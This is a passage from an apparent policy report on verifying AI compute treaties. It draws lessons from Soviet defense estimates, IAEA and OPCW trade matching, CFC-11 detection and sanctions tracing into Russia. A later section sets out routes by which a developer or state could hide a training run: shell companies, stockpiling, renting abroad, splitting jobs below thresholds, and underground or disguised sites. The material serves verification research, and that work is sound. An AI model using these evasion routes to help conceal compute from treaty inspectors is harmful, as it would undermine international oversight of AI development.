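| Spending in 1975 | 34 billion rubles | 55–60 billion rubles |
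| Annual growth | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of gross national product (GNP) | less than 8% | 11–13% |

Earlier CIA studies had put Soviet defense spending at 6–8% of GNP, so the new figure was nearly double. The CIA attributed about 90% of the increase to a better understanding of Soviet prices and costs. The Soviet Union was using far more of its economy than the CIA had estimated to produce forces the agency already knew about.

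Noren acknowledges that the 1976 revision damaged the CIA's credibility. A Defense Department official later told a review panel about growing distrust of the estimates, and a Senate staff member cited the revision as an example of the problem. Noren points out that the CIA lost credibility just as better technical intelligence was improving its estimates of the forces themselves.

Two of the strongest critics were William Lee, a former CIA employee, and the economist Steven Rosefielde. According to Harrison, they argued that the CIA had left out some military activities, underestimated improvements in Soviet weapons, and kept too much of its evidence secret. They also suspected that the CIA had raised its estimates only because it had learned of a secret Soviet figure of 50 billion rubles for 1970. The CIA replied that its work on prices would have led to the revision anyway.

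Lee calculated spending on weapons by taking the total output of the Soviet machinery industry and subtracting everything that went to civilian users or into stocks. Harrison warns that small errors in large totals can cause a large error in the remainder. If machinery output is worth 100 billion rubles and civilian users take 80 billion, weapons account for 20 billion. But if each total could be off by 2%, the true figure is anywhere from 16.4 to 23.6 billion, and a chip balance is open to the same kind of error.

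A government can also prevent such a calculation by withholding one of the totals. Harrison cites a 1937 Soviet document in which officials recognized that publishing too much about heavy industry would let outsiders work out how many weapons the military was buying.

Lee, Rosefielde and the CIA disagreed bitterly, but they arrived at fairly similar spending figures and drew very different conclusions from them. Rosefielde thought the CIA's errors had left the United States unprepared for war. Lee thought the errors had made the United States too interested in arms control, because the American economy had spare capacity for a faster arms race and the Soviet economy had none.

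### Missing a change in the trend

The CIA was also slow to notice when Soviet behavior changed. Spending on new weapons leveled off after 1975, but the CIA kept reporting that total defense spending was growing by 4–5% a year. In a major study in April 1981, which drew on more than 40 research projects, the CIA concluded that spending would have to keep rising to pay for the programs already under way.

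Analysts found the slowdown when they reviewed the estimates in 1982, and the CIA announced it the following year. Noren writes that senior people at the CIA and the Defense Department strongly resisted the new figures because President Reagan was expanding the American military. In 1986 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) changed the date again and agreed that the slowdown had begun in 1974, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*.

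An error like this compounds. If analysts assume annual growth of 4.5% when the true rate is 2%, their estimate is 18% too high after seven years. Analysts monitoring AI could likewise miss a slowdown or a sudden acceleration if they fill gaps in the data by assuming that a country's computing capacity is still growing at last year's rate.

### The official Soviet budget

The Soviet Union published a defense budget of 17.1 billion rubles for 1980, less than its people spent on sugar and sweets in government stores, according to the Hoover Institution. It mainly covered running the armed forces day to day. The government hid spending on weapons and military research in a part of the state budget meant for developing the economy. Former Soviet officials cited by Harrison said it did this to influence arms control negotiations.

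Western estimates for the same year varied widely.

| Source | Soviet defense spending in 1980 | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| Published Soviet budget | 17.1 billion rubles | 2.8% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 48.7 billion rubles | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget on the basis adopted in 1989 | 48.9 billion rubles | 7.9% |
| Dmitri Steinberg, an independent scholar | 81.2 billion rubles | 13.1% |
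| CIA | 94 billion rubles | 15.2% |
| William Lee | 93–106 billion rubles | 15.0–17.1% |
| DIA | 96–107 billion rubles | 15.5–17.3% |

In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev's government decided in principle to be more open about its military, but officials argued for more than two years about what to publish. Papers in the Hoover archives show that in April 1987 the party official Oleg Beliakov proposed inventing a believable figure for military spending. He suggested calculating how much the leading capitalist countries spent per person and as a share of GNP, then choosing a Soviet figure that compared well with theirs.

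Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the general staff, opposed disclosure partly because he thought the true figure would look too low. To make anyone believe it, the government would have to explain Soviet wages, prices and subsidies as well.

On May 30, 1989, Gorbachev finally raised the official figure for that year's defense budget from 20.2 billion rubles to 77.3 billion, or 8.4% of gross domestic product. CIA analysts thought the real total might be 130–160 billion, because the new figure probably left out subsidies to the arms industry. In *Secrets, Lies, and Half Truths*, Harrison judges the new figures "probably better than a half-truth".

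Later documents have not settled the question. Harrison obtained a photocopy of a Soviet report, dated January 1981, that gives a higher spending figure than any earlier estimate, but he could not establish that it was genuine. Soviet leaders may also not have known the true cost. Gorbachev recalled that only two or three people had access to the real figure, and some Western observers suspected that nobody did.

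A treaty verifier should therefore be careful with any national total a government declares, including a total for AI spending or computing capacity. The government might invent a plausible number or not know the true one. A list of individual sites would be more useful because inspectors could visit some of them.

### Counting launchers from satellites

The United States did not depend on the CIA's spending estimates to verify arms control treaties. The first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), signed in 1972, limited how many launchers the United States and the Soviet Union could have for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. Each side used its own satellites and other national technical means to check the other's compliance. Both promised not to interfere with these or deliberately hide launchers from them.

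Missile silos were good to count because they were large, stayed in one place, took months to build and had no civilian use. Missiles in storage were much harder to find, so arms control negotiators limited launchers instead. When the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet military spending in 1976, the number of silos in its satellite photographs did not change.

Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so SALT II used a counting rule. If either side had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1979, but the United States never ratified it.

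AI negotiators could use a similar rule and count every data center above a certain size as capable of a large training run, whatever its owner said it was doing. They would then not need to distinguish training from other work. But the rule would restrict a lot of ordinary computing, whereas the SALT rules affected only weapons. Satellite estimates of a data center's capacity are also much less exact than a count of silos.

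The Hoover Institution considers the new Soviet budget figure a probably necessary but minor step toward the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991. Disclosing and verifying the number and location of Soviet forces still mattered more.

### A weapons program inside a civilian industry

Economic estimates and satellites both revealed little about the Soviet biological weapons program. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop or produce such weapons, then greatly expanded its program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization that officially developed medicines and other civilian products. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people but was small compared with the Soviet armed forces or industry as a whole.

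Producing anthrax takes fermentation tanks, nutrients and skilled microbiologists, all of which vaccine and antibiotic factories also use. Trade or production statistics could show that the Soviet Union was expanding its biotechnology industry, but not what the equipment was for. Satellites could photograph the factories, but many looked like ordinary biochemical plants.

National spending estimates did not help either. If the program had cost 1 billion rubles in 1980, it would have equaled only one-thirteenth of the gap between the CIA's estimate of Soviet defense spending and the DIA's highest estimate. A training run of 10^24 FLOP in a commercial data center would be similarly hard to find.

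In 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western intelligence learned how large the Soviet biological weapons program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and concluded, despite their hosts' denials, that the Soviet Union had been developing weapons there.

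## Trade records in treaties and sanctions

Treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and the ozone layer require states to report production or trade to an international body. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and does not require its members to declare their trade in fermentation tanks. Since Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, sanctions officials have had to trace electronics entering the country without them.

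### Nuclear accounts and what they missed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not use their civilian uranium and plutonium to make them. Each country declares the material at its sites, and inspectors count it, take samples and seal what is in storage. For each plant, they calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

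Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and has 560 kg left. It should have 600 kg, so 40 kg is unaccounted for, enough for five bombs at the IAEA's planning figure of 8 kg each. But if the plant can measure the plutonium passing through it only to within 1%, the error could be 80 kg, and there may be no real loss. AI chips are easier to account for, because an inspector with access can count them and read their serial numbers.

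The reliability of these accounts depends on how much access inspectors have. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, notes that Iran had 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% in June 2025 and that the IAEA has been unable to verify the stockpile since.

Accounts of declared material also do not cover undeclared sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Meanwhile, Iraq was developing uranium enrichment in other buildings there and at sites it had not declared. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to any site in Iraq. With help from a defector, they found the program within months.

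Export controls had also missed much of Iraq's secret nuclear program. Goodman and Stern (2023), in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, explain that Iraq relied on imports, including dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The main nuclear exporters had no common rules for such goods until after the program was discovered. Their customs offices probably recorded many of the shipments, but as machine tools or electrical parts.

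*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) finds that the older inspection system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and that Iraq's near success drove governments to strengthen it. The stronger system has had no known major failure, which is encouraging, but this record cannot include undiscovered violations.

### Export reports and the Khan network

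The stronger system is based on the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), usually called the Additional Protocol. Within 60 days of the end of each quarter, a country that accepts it must report every export of listed nuclear equipment, including the quantity, the date and where the buyer intends to use it. The importing government confirms a shipment only if the IAEA asks, and has 60 days to reply.

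The IAEA might therefore not receive the report of a January 1 export until May 30, and the importer's confirmation might not arrive until July 29, 209 days after the shipment. If a chip treaty used the same timetable and the large reference project started its run on January 1, both reports would arrive before the run finished, but far too late to stop it at the EU's threshold.

If the two reports differ, the IAEA normally asks the government for an explanation. It can then request access to inspect the place where the equipment is supposed to be, usually with at least 24 hours' notice. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 144 of the 191 states with inspection agreements also had an Additional Protocol in force in June 2025.

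Goodman and Stern point out that the protocol's equipment list dates from April 1994. It came from a control list that exporting countries have since amended 13 times, but nobody has formally proposed amending the protocol's version. The protocol lets the IAEA's board change the list without a new treaty, so the procedure is not the main obstacle. A treaty that listed AI chips by model would be out of date much sooner, since Nvidia replaces its leading chip about every two years. A definition based on computing speed would last longer.

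Compulsory reports might not have caught the network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who led his country's enrichment program. From 1987, the network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. It bought parts from companies in several countries and moved many of them through Dubai. In October 2003, American and British intelligence agencies had the ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya.

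A Malaysian manufacturer had made the centrifuge parts and said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Neither Malaysia nor Libya had an Additional Protocol in force. Even if Malaysia had, a manufacturer that did not recognize its products as centrifuge parts would not have reported them. Malaysia's recorded exports to Dubai could have matched Dubai's recorded imports from Malaysia perfectly, because the deception concerned the parts' purpose and final destination. Informants inside the network revealed the deception.

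### How the IAEA evaluates a country

The IAEA now uses a process called state evaluation, in which analysts compare a government's declarations with inspection results, commercial satellite images, news reports and trade records to check for inconsistencies.

Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes how one analyst compares declarations with national trade statistics and UN Comtrade. The analyst checks quantities, dates, and the names and addresses of buyers and sellers. The IAEA regularly monitors trade in uranium and reactor parts, but looks at carbon fiber, lasers and other dual-use goods case by case. An unexplained transfer can lead to questions for the government or a visit.

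Nuclear analysts, like anyone looking for AI servers in trade data, have to work with product codes that also cover ordinary goods. *Understanding nuclear trade*, by Versino, Cojazzi and Contini, gives the example of pressure transducers, which can measure uranium gas in an enrichment plant. Customs offices record them under HS code 9026.20, along with ordinary pressure gauges. The controlled instruments cost about $1,000 each, so the analysts kept only months in which a country's average price was between $800 and $1,200.

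This works for small shipments but can fail when a month's figures combine cheap and expensive products. If a country imports 100 controlled transducers at $1,000 each and 900 gauges at $20 each, the average price is $118, and the filter discards the month. A smuggler could hide AI servers in a large order of cheap computers to get past a similar filter.

The *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016-2020* quantifies the uncertainty by estimating the probability that trade under a code consists of a controlled product and the probability that the product is for nuclear use. A similar calculation for AI shows how little one can learn about training from the codes. About half of the trade under the Federal Reserve's three codes in early 2025 was AI hardware, and final training runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute that year. If OpenAI were typical, less than an eighth of the trade would be for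 final training runs.

*Commodity and country-based views* (Versino, Heine and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer edition of the atlas, which uses Comtrade data that French researchers have adjusted to reconcile exporters' and importers' figures. The adjustment gives a clearer map of world trade, but it removes the disagreements an investigator would want to examine, so a treaty verifier should keep the original figures as well.

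Trade statistics can also indicate what a country is able to make. *The use of trade statistics to map States' nuclear related industrial capabilities* (Versino, Marinova and colleagues, 2018) tested an index that divides a product's share of a country's exports by its share of world exports. If servers made up 10% of a country's exports and 2% of the world's, the country would score 5. For AI, a high score might only mean that the country assembles servers from imported chips, as Mexico does.

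The IAEA's evaluations of states are slow, even with inspectors and compulsory declarations. In 2026, the European External Action Service counted 75 states for which the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. The IAEA was still evaluating another 63 states that had both an inspection agreement and an Additional Protocol.

### State evaluation for AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considers how 24 of the IAEA's tools might apply to AI and discusses three in detail.

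| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility, according to Krawec |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of news, research, company statements and hardware shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports by governments | Voluntary reports by AI developers | Medium |
| Inventory of nuclear material at each site | Confidential inventory of hardware at each data center | Low |

The ratings measure how easily someone could set up each tool, not how much it would reveal. A researcher could start the database without anyone's permission, and Epoch AI already maintains several with a similar purpose. But it would mostly contain what developers and governments had chosen to publish. The hardware inventory would be far better evidence, but Krawec rates it low because it needs an international body with the power to demand the information.

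The IAEA's experience with voluntary reports is not very promising. Goodman and Stern note that 35 states and the European Union had joined its voluntary trade-reporting scheme by 2022, but few submitted reports. Part of the reason is that the Additional Protocol had made similar reports compulsory. Voluntary reports on AI would have no compulsory system to back them up, and a developer could leave a secret project out of its reports.

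Krawec argues that the IAEA's method works because it compares government declarations, the agency's own inspections, and outside sources. An AI verifier today would have only outside sources and whatever developers chose to disclose. Comparing the two would add little when the outside source is based on the developer's disclosure, as when a news article draws on a company's press release.

### Chemical shipments that do not match

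The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts the chemicals it covers into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. Those in Schedules 2 and 3 have more industrial uses, and the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* notes that factories often produce Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Members declare their imports and exports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which compares the importer's and exporter's declarations for each transfer.

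OPCW (2025) counted 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting thresholds in 2023 and found discrepancies in 567 of them, or 70%. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives a similar share for 2019, with discrepancies in 581 of 817 transfers, or 71%.

The thresholds already exclude small differences. For Schedule 3 chemicals, two countries' annual totals count as a discrepancy only if they differ by more than 30 tonnes. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists common innocent causes of discrepancies, most of which could also affect reports on AI hardware.

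| Cause | Example with chemicals | Possible equivalent with AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Confused units | One country reads "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half | One country counts servers, the other counts the eight chips in each |
| Wrong product | An exporter declares one listed chemical as another | An importer declares a complete server as parts |
| Mixtures | A country reports the weight of the whole mixture | A country reports the value of the server as if it were all chips |
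| Year-end shipments | Goods leave in December and arrive in January | The same |
| Goods in transit | An exporter names a country the goods only passed through | An exporter names the distributor's country |
| Different thresholds | One country ignores small shipments | One country ignores orders for a few servers |

A single year-end shipment can cause two discrepancies, one in the year it left and another in the year it arrived.

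Legitimate trade produces discrepancies so often that a discrepancy is very weak evidence of diversion. Suppose that one of the 807 transfers concealed a diversion and produced a discrepancy. An inspector who picked a discrepancy at random would have a 1 in 567 chance of finding it, compared with 1 in 807 for an inspector who picked from all the transfers. Concentrating on large discrepancies that recur every year would improve the odds.

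The OPCW also lacks the capacity to follow up every discrepancy with an inspection. It carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024, covering 18% of the eligible Schedule 2 plants but only 3% of the Schedule 3 plants. It usually responds to a discrepancy by writing to both governments to ask them to check their records. A member that suspects cheating can demand a special inspection at short notice, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

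Matching can work much better, as it did for Schedule 1 chemicals in 2023, when both countries declared 28 of the 29 transfers. The convention requires both governments to notify the OPCW at least 30 days before each shipment, which forces them to agree on the details in advance. There were also only 29 shipments to match, compared with 1,613 for the other two schedules.

### CFC-11 in the atmosphere

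The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. By September 30 each year, every member must report how much of these chemicals it produced, imported and exported the year before. Members agreed to end nearly all production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Reported production fell almost to zero.

In May 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual CFC-11 emissions had nevertheless risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. They had measured the air at stations far from any factory and found that the concentration of CFC-11 was falling more slowly than expected. An expert panel under the protocol later estimated that emissions this large would have required 40,000–70,000 tonnes of new production a year, because much of the gas stays trapped in foam.

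Detection took more than five years. The atmosphere contained about 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11, so the extra emissions added only 0.24% a year. Old foam and refrigerators were also leaking tens of thousands of tonnes each year. The researchers had to rule out changes in winds and in the rate of those leaks before concluding that someone was probably making more CFC-11.

Finding the source took another year. In May 2019, Rigby and colleagues reported, also in *Nature*, that measurements in South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. CFC-11 emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, at least 40% of the global increase. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11.

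Comparing exports with imports would not have revealed CFC-11 made and sold within China, just as it would not reveal Huawei chips installed there. Customs figures also became less specific in 2012, when an HS revision replaced CFC-11's own six-digit code with one it shared with other CFCs.

The protocol has no inspectors, so China carried out the investigation. Its officials found some illegal production, but far too little to explain the emissions. Global emissions had nevertheless fallen back to about their earlier level by 2019, apparently because of public exposure and stricter Chinese enforcement.

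### Tracing electronics into Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and their allies restricted exports of electronics that could be useful in weapons. In April, Russia's customs service stopped publishing detailed trade figures, saying it wanted to avoid speculation. When it resumed about a year later, it released figures only for broad product groups, without a breakdown by partner country.

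Russia's trading partners kept publishing their own trade statistics. By 2024, the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan had agreed on a list of 50 six-digit HS codes for the goods Russia most needed for its weapons. An analyst could add up other countries' reported exports to Russia under these codes, then look for countries that had suddenly begun buying more of these goods from the West and selling more of them to Russia.

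According to U.S. government documents that *The New York Times* described in April 2023, Armenia's imports of chips and processors from the United States rose by 515% in 2022, and those from the EU by 212%. Armenia sent 97% of these products on to Russia. Bloomberg reported that Kazakhstan's exports of advanced semiconductors to Russia rose from $12,000 in 2021 to $3.7 million in 2022.

Such growth rates can make a minor route look important. The KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics calculated that Russia imported $8.8 billion of the most important restricted goods between January and October 2023, only 10% less than before the sanctions. Kazakhstan's $3.7 million would be 0.04% of that. The Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* found at least $740 million of American-branded chips in records of individual Russian imports from the ten months after the invasion. About three-quarters of those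 shipments came from Hong Kong or mainland China.

The *Financial Times* reported in May 2023 that about half of $2 billion in restricted EU exports to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia did not appear in those countries' import figures. All three countries belong to a customs union with Russia, and goods traveling overland to Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan often cross Russian territory, where a truck could unload without reaching the buyer named in its papers. Ordinary errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap, which is far larger than the difference of about 3% between American and Taiwanese figures for computer hardware.

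Investigators also had physical evidence from Russian weapons and equipment. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, found at least 450 types of foreign component in 27 Russian military systems, many of them recovered in Ukraine. Like the serial numbers on captured German tires, the components showed who had made them, and investigators could sometimes trace the sale. Investigators could not visit the Russian factories, so Western governments blacklisted traders and pressed countries along the routes to tighten their controls. Kazakhstan began tracking goods in transit electronically in April 2023.

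The tracing worked reasonably well because Russia bought openly from countries that still published their trade. AI servers smuggled to a Chinese company would be harder to trace, because China's trading partners could not report a shipment they did not know had gone there.

### AI chips on the same scale

| Good | Can reports identify it? | Is reporting compulsory? | Is there an independent physical check? | Can a mismatch lead to an international inspection? |
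|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Yes | Yes | Yes, inspectors measure it | Yes |
| Listed nuclear equipment | Yes, if the seller recognizes it | In states with an Additional Protocol | Sometimes, at the buyer's site | Yes |
| Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals | Yes, with frequent errors | Yes | At a small share of plants | Rarely, since a letter is the usual response |
| CFC-11 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the air | No |
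| Electronics for Russia | Partly, by HS code | To national customs offices | Yes, in captured weapons | No |
| AI chips | By model, but not by HS code | To national customs offices and export licensers | Of buildings and power, rarely of chips | No |

AI chips could do well on the first two questions, since they have serial numbers and already need customs declarations. A treaty would need to make both countries send the model, quantity, serial numbers and installation address to a common body, which could match the two reports as the OPCW does for Schedule 1 chemicals.

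A suitable threshold would keep the number of notices manageable. If half of the $272 billion of trade under the three codes in the first half of 2025 was AI hardware, at most 13,600 shipments could have been worth $10 million or more. That is about 75 a day, which a computer could easily match but two governments could not discuss one by one. Buyers could avoid the threshold by splitting their orders, so the body would also need each buyer's running total. The OPCW has had this problem with countries that apply its thresholds to each company and leave small traders out of the national figure.

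Chips are harder to check physically. They leave no chemical trace in the air, and a data center gives off the same heat whether its chips were declared or smuggled. Satellite estimates of a site's power are too rough to reveal 10,000 extra chips among 100,000, though inspectors could find them by counting.

No international body has the right to send inspectors. The closest precedent is the American and Singaporean inspection of a Megaspeed site. It followed much the same order as an IAEA inquiry, with questions about the records first and a visit afterward. But it depended on the two governments cooperating, and a country hiding its own AI project would have no reason to let inspectors in.

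## How a project could stay out of the figures

A developer that wants to hide a training effort must keep it out of several records at once. Later studies have added to the evasion routes that Wasil and colleagues described. Most of these routes remove a project from one or two records but leave it in others, where it may become easier to see.

| Route | Records it defeats | Records it leaves intact | Main cost |
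|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediary companies | Buyers' names in customs, company and permit records | Chip production, total imports, electricity | Middlemen's fees and more people who know |
| Domestic chips | Import statistics | Factory output, electricity, buildings | Scarcer or slower chips |
| Older chips | Tracking of new chips | Electricity, buildings | Nearly twice the power |
| Stockpiles bought before an agreement | Records that begin with the agreement | Earlier trade and sales figures | Chips that lose value while idle |
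| Renting abroad | Trade, construction and power figures at home | The cloud company's bills and logs | Dependence on a foreign company |
| Splitting a run across sites | Records of individual sites | Total chips, spending and electricity | Extra buildings and harder engineering |
| On-site power | Utility sales and grid demand | Fuel, emissions, waste heat | Generators and fuel |
| Disguise as another industry | Satellite images, permits | Chip production and imports | A cover story that other statistics can contradict |
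| Official secrecy | National statistics, permits, tenders | Trading partners' figures, satellite images | Suspicion |

### Hiding who has the chips

Shell companies hide the real buyer of a chip, but the chip maker still counts the sale. According to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips, from TSMC in violation of American export controls. Anyone adding up TSMC's output would have counted these dies but assigned them to the wrong owner.

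Huawei's 910C contains two dies, so two million dies would be enough for a million chips, or about 750,000 H100-equivalents before any losses in assembly. That could explain how Huawei supplied most of China's 720,000 H100-equivalents of non-Nvidia hardware even though an American official expected it to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents suggests that intermediaries can also move finished chips on a large scale.

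Domestic chips don't pass through customs, so import statistics don't count them. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least 80% of the chips in China's planned national network of data centers would be domestic, which means import statistics would cover at most a fifth of them. But Chinese officials had announced the size of the investment in January 2025, almost a year and a half before Bloomberg's report, so policy documents were an early sign of the program.

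Using older chips makes a project easier to spot in electricity records. The large reference project would need about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100s to match the speed of 100,000 H100s. At maximum draw, the A100s would use 128 MW and the H100s 70 MW, not counting servers and cooling. A treaty might also fail to cover some of the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialized AI chips and leave open whether someone could break a compute limit with consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors.

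A country that expects an agreement can buy chips or components beforehand. The Institute for Progress reports that American plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before the rules took effect in December 2024, which gave Huawei time to stockpile a year's supply. Treaty negotiations could easily last longer than six months, which would leave more time to stockpile.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated with 80% confidence that China could hide 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing power by diverting chips for a year before a deal with the United States, according to a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*. That would be about 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's earlier total. The estimate assumes competent American enforcement and covers only diversion that leaves no unambiguous evidence.

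Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the same group's view that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips by using customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Outsiders cannot see these records. Epoch AI, working from public information, has located 46% of the world's AI computing capacity.

### Renting chips in another country

A developer that rents chips abroad imports no hardware, builds no facilities and uses almost no electricity at home. Its country's balance of payments should record the rent as an import of computer services, but that category also includes software and technical support. A chip balance would not reveal the project, because the rented chips have a known owner and address. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in their dataset, but they caution that many systems can be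 used remotely, so a system's location does not show who uses it.

The cloud company has records of who pays and how many chips each customer uses. A regulator in the host country could demand those records, but a foreign verifier would need that country's help to get them.

Customers can also divide their work to stay below a reporting threshold. Suppose cloud companies had to report every job above 10^25 FLOP. A customer could split a 10^26 FLOP run into twenty equal jobs, each half the size of the threshold. Seferis and Fist call this "compute structuring", similar to bank regulators' use of "structuring" for splitting up cash deposits. They propose a detection method for cloud companies and report that it works well in the scenarios they analyzed, but they also examine future trends in AI workloads that could undermine it. A developer that divided its work among several cloud companies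 would be harder to catch unless the companies shared information.

### Splitting a run across sites

In 2023, Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method in which separate groups of chips exchange results after about 500 adjustments to the model instead of after each one. Eight groups matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. However, the largest model in the experiments had 400 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

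Companies have a legitimate reason to improve methods for training across several locations. Pilz and colleagues calculated that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 GW in 2030 if past trends continued, and they expect power shortages to push developers toward this approach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes its growing success as a problem for inspectors looking for hidden clusters. The paper suggests that data center suppliers' documents could help, because a site needs many specialized components besides chips.

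A developer could split the large project into ten sites of 14.5 MW or a hundred sites of 1.45 MW. The total chips and electricity would stay roughly the same, so national records would show as much as before, but local records that would reveal the single site might miss the smaller ones.

Splitting a run also gives a monitor more chances to find part of it. If each of a hundred sites had an independent 5% chance of discovery, the probability that all stayed hidden would be 0.95^100, or 0.6%. Finding one site would expose only 1% of the chips, but its staff, suppliers and network connections could lead investigators to the rest.

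### Hiding the site

Behind-the-meter power keeps a site out of utility records, and a state might also be able to hide the generators. Scher and Thiergart point out that reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, about what 100,000 H100s need. Few countries have such reactors, and diverting one would be very expensive.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) compare three ways to conceal a site of that size. They consider an underwater site technically possible but a poor choice. Power and cooling would be manageable, but technicians could not easily reach broken equipment. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000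 chips would be interrupted about every half hour.

An underground site would be easier to maintain, and its builders could pass off the construction as mining or civil engineering. Scher and Thiergart warn that monitoring might not distinguish a data center from other underground construction. Teague and colleagues think that an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier still, because deliveries and staff would attract little attention. A monitor would be most likely to notice an underwater site during construction or repair, whereas a land site might be easier to detect once it was running.

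Disguising a project as another business can create contradictions in other statistics. At the electricity use given earlier, an aluminum smelter drawing 145 MW should produce about 94,000 tonnes of metal a year. If no metal left the site, its sales and freight records would not match its power bill. A cover business with no physical product would be harder to check this way.

### How small a site can escape notice

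Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: bringing new chips under control, preventing violations at monitored sites, and finding hidden sites. For each task, they look for the lowest limit that can still be enforced. They conclude that the search for hidden sites fails first as the limit falls, because a smaller hidden site looks more like an ordinary building, while inspectors can watch known chips one by one whatever the limit is.

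One study finds that monitors could detect most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, if nobody deliberately concealed them. Its evidence comes mainly from the cooling equipment visible on and around buildings.

| Size of site | Typical cooling equipment | How common it is on American commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents, 10 MW | Large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | 3% of buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower |
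| 1,000 H100-equivalents, 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3% have central chillers, including many hospitals and hotels |
| 100 H100-equivalents, 0.1 MW | Ordinary packaged air conditioners | 43% have them |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square meters, and a building that small would rarely need a large group of cooling towers. But the United States has almost six million commercial buildings, so equipment found at only 3% of them would be at more than 170,000. An analyst would therefore have to judge the equipment's size and arrangement as well as its presence.

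The 10 MW figure also relies on a program, published by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer in 2025, that classifies buildings in satellite images as data centers or something else. The classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might detect sites well below 10 MW. Four misses are also weak evidence that small sites are undetectable, because a classifier that detects half of such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

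The detection rate does not show how often the classifier mistakes other buildings for data centers. If a country had 100,000 large industrial buildings and 50 hidden data centers, a false alarm rate of 1% would give inspectors about 1,000 wrong addresses.

*Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a benchmark for identifying infrastructure in satellite data, gives a less encouraging result. It uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real data centers a model finds with the share of its data center labels that are correct. The best model scored 0.51 for data centers, compared with 0.29 for a baseline using random features. If the two shares were equal, the best model would miss about half the data centers, and about half its data center labels would be wrong. Clymer's classifier was tested differently, so these scores do not refute his result, but they are a reason not to rely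 on it alone.

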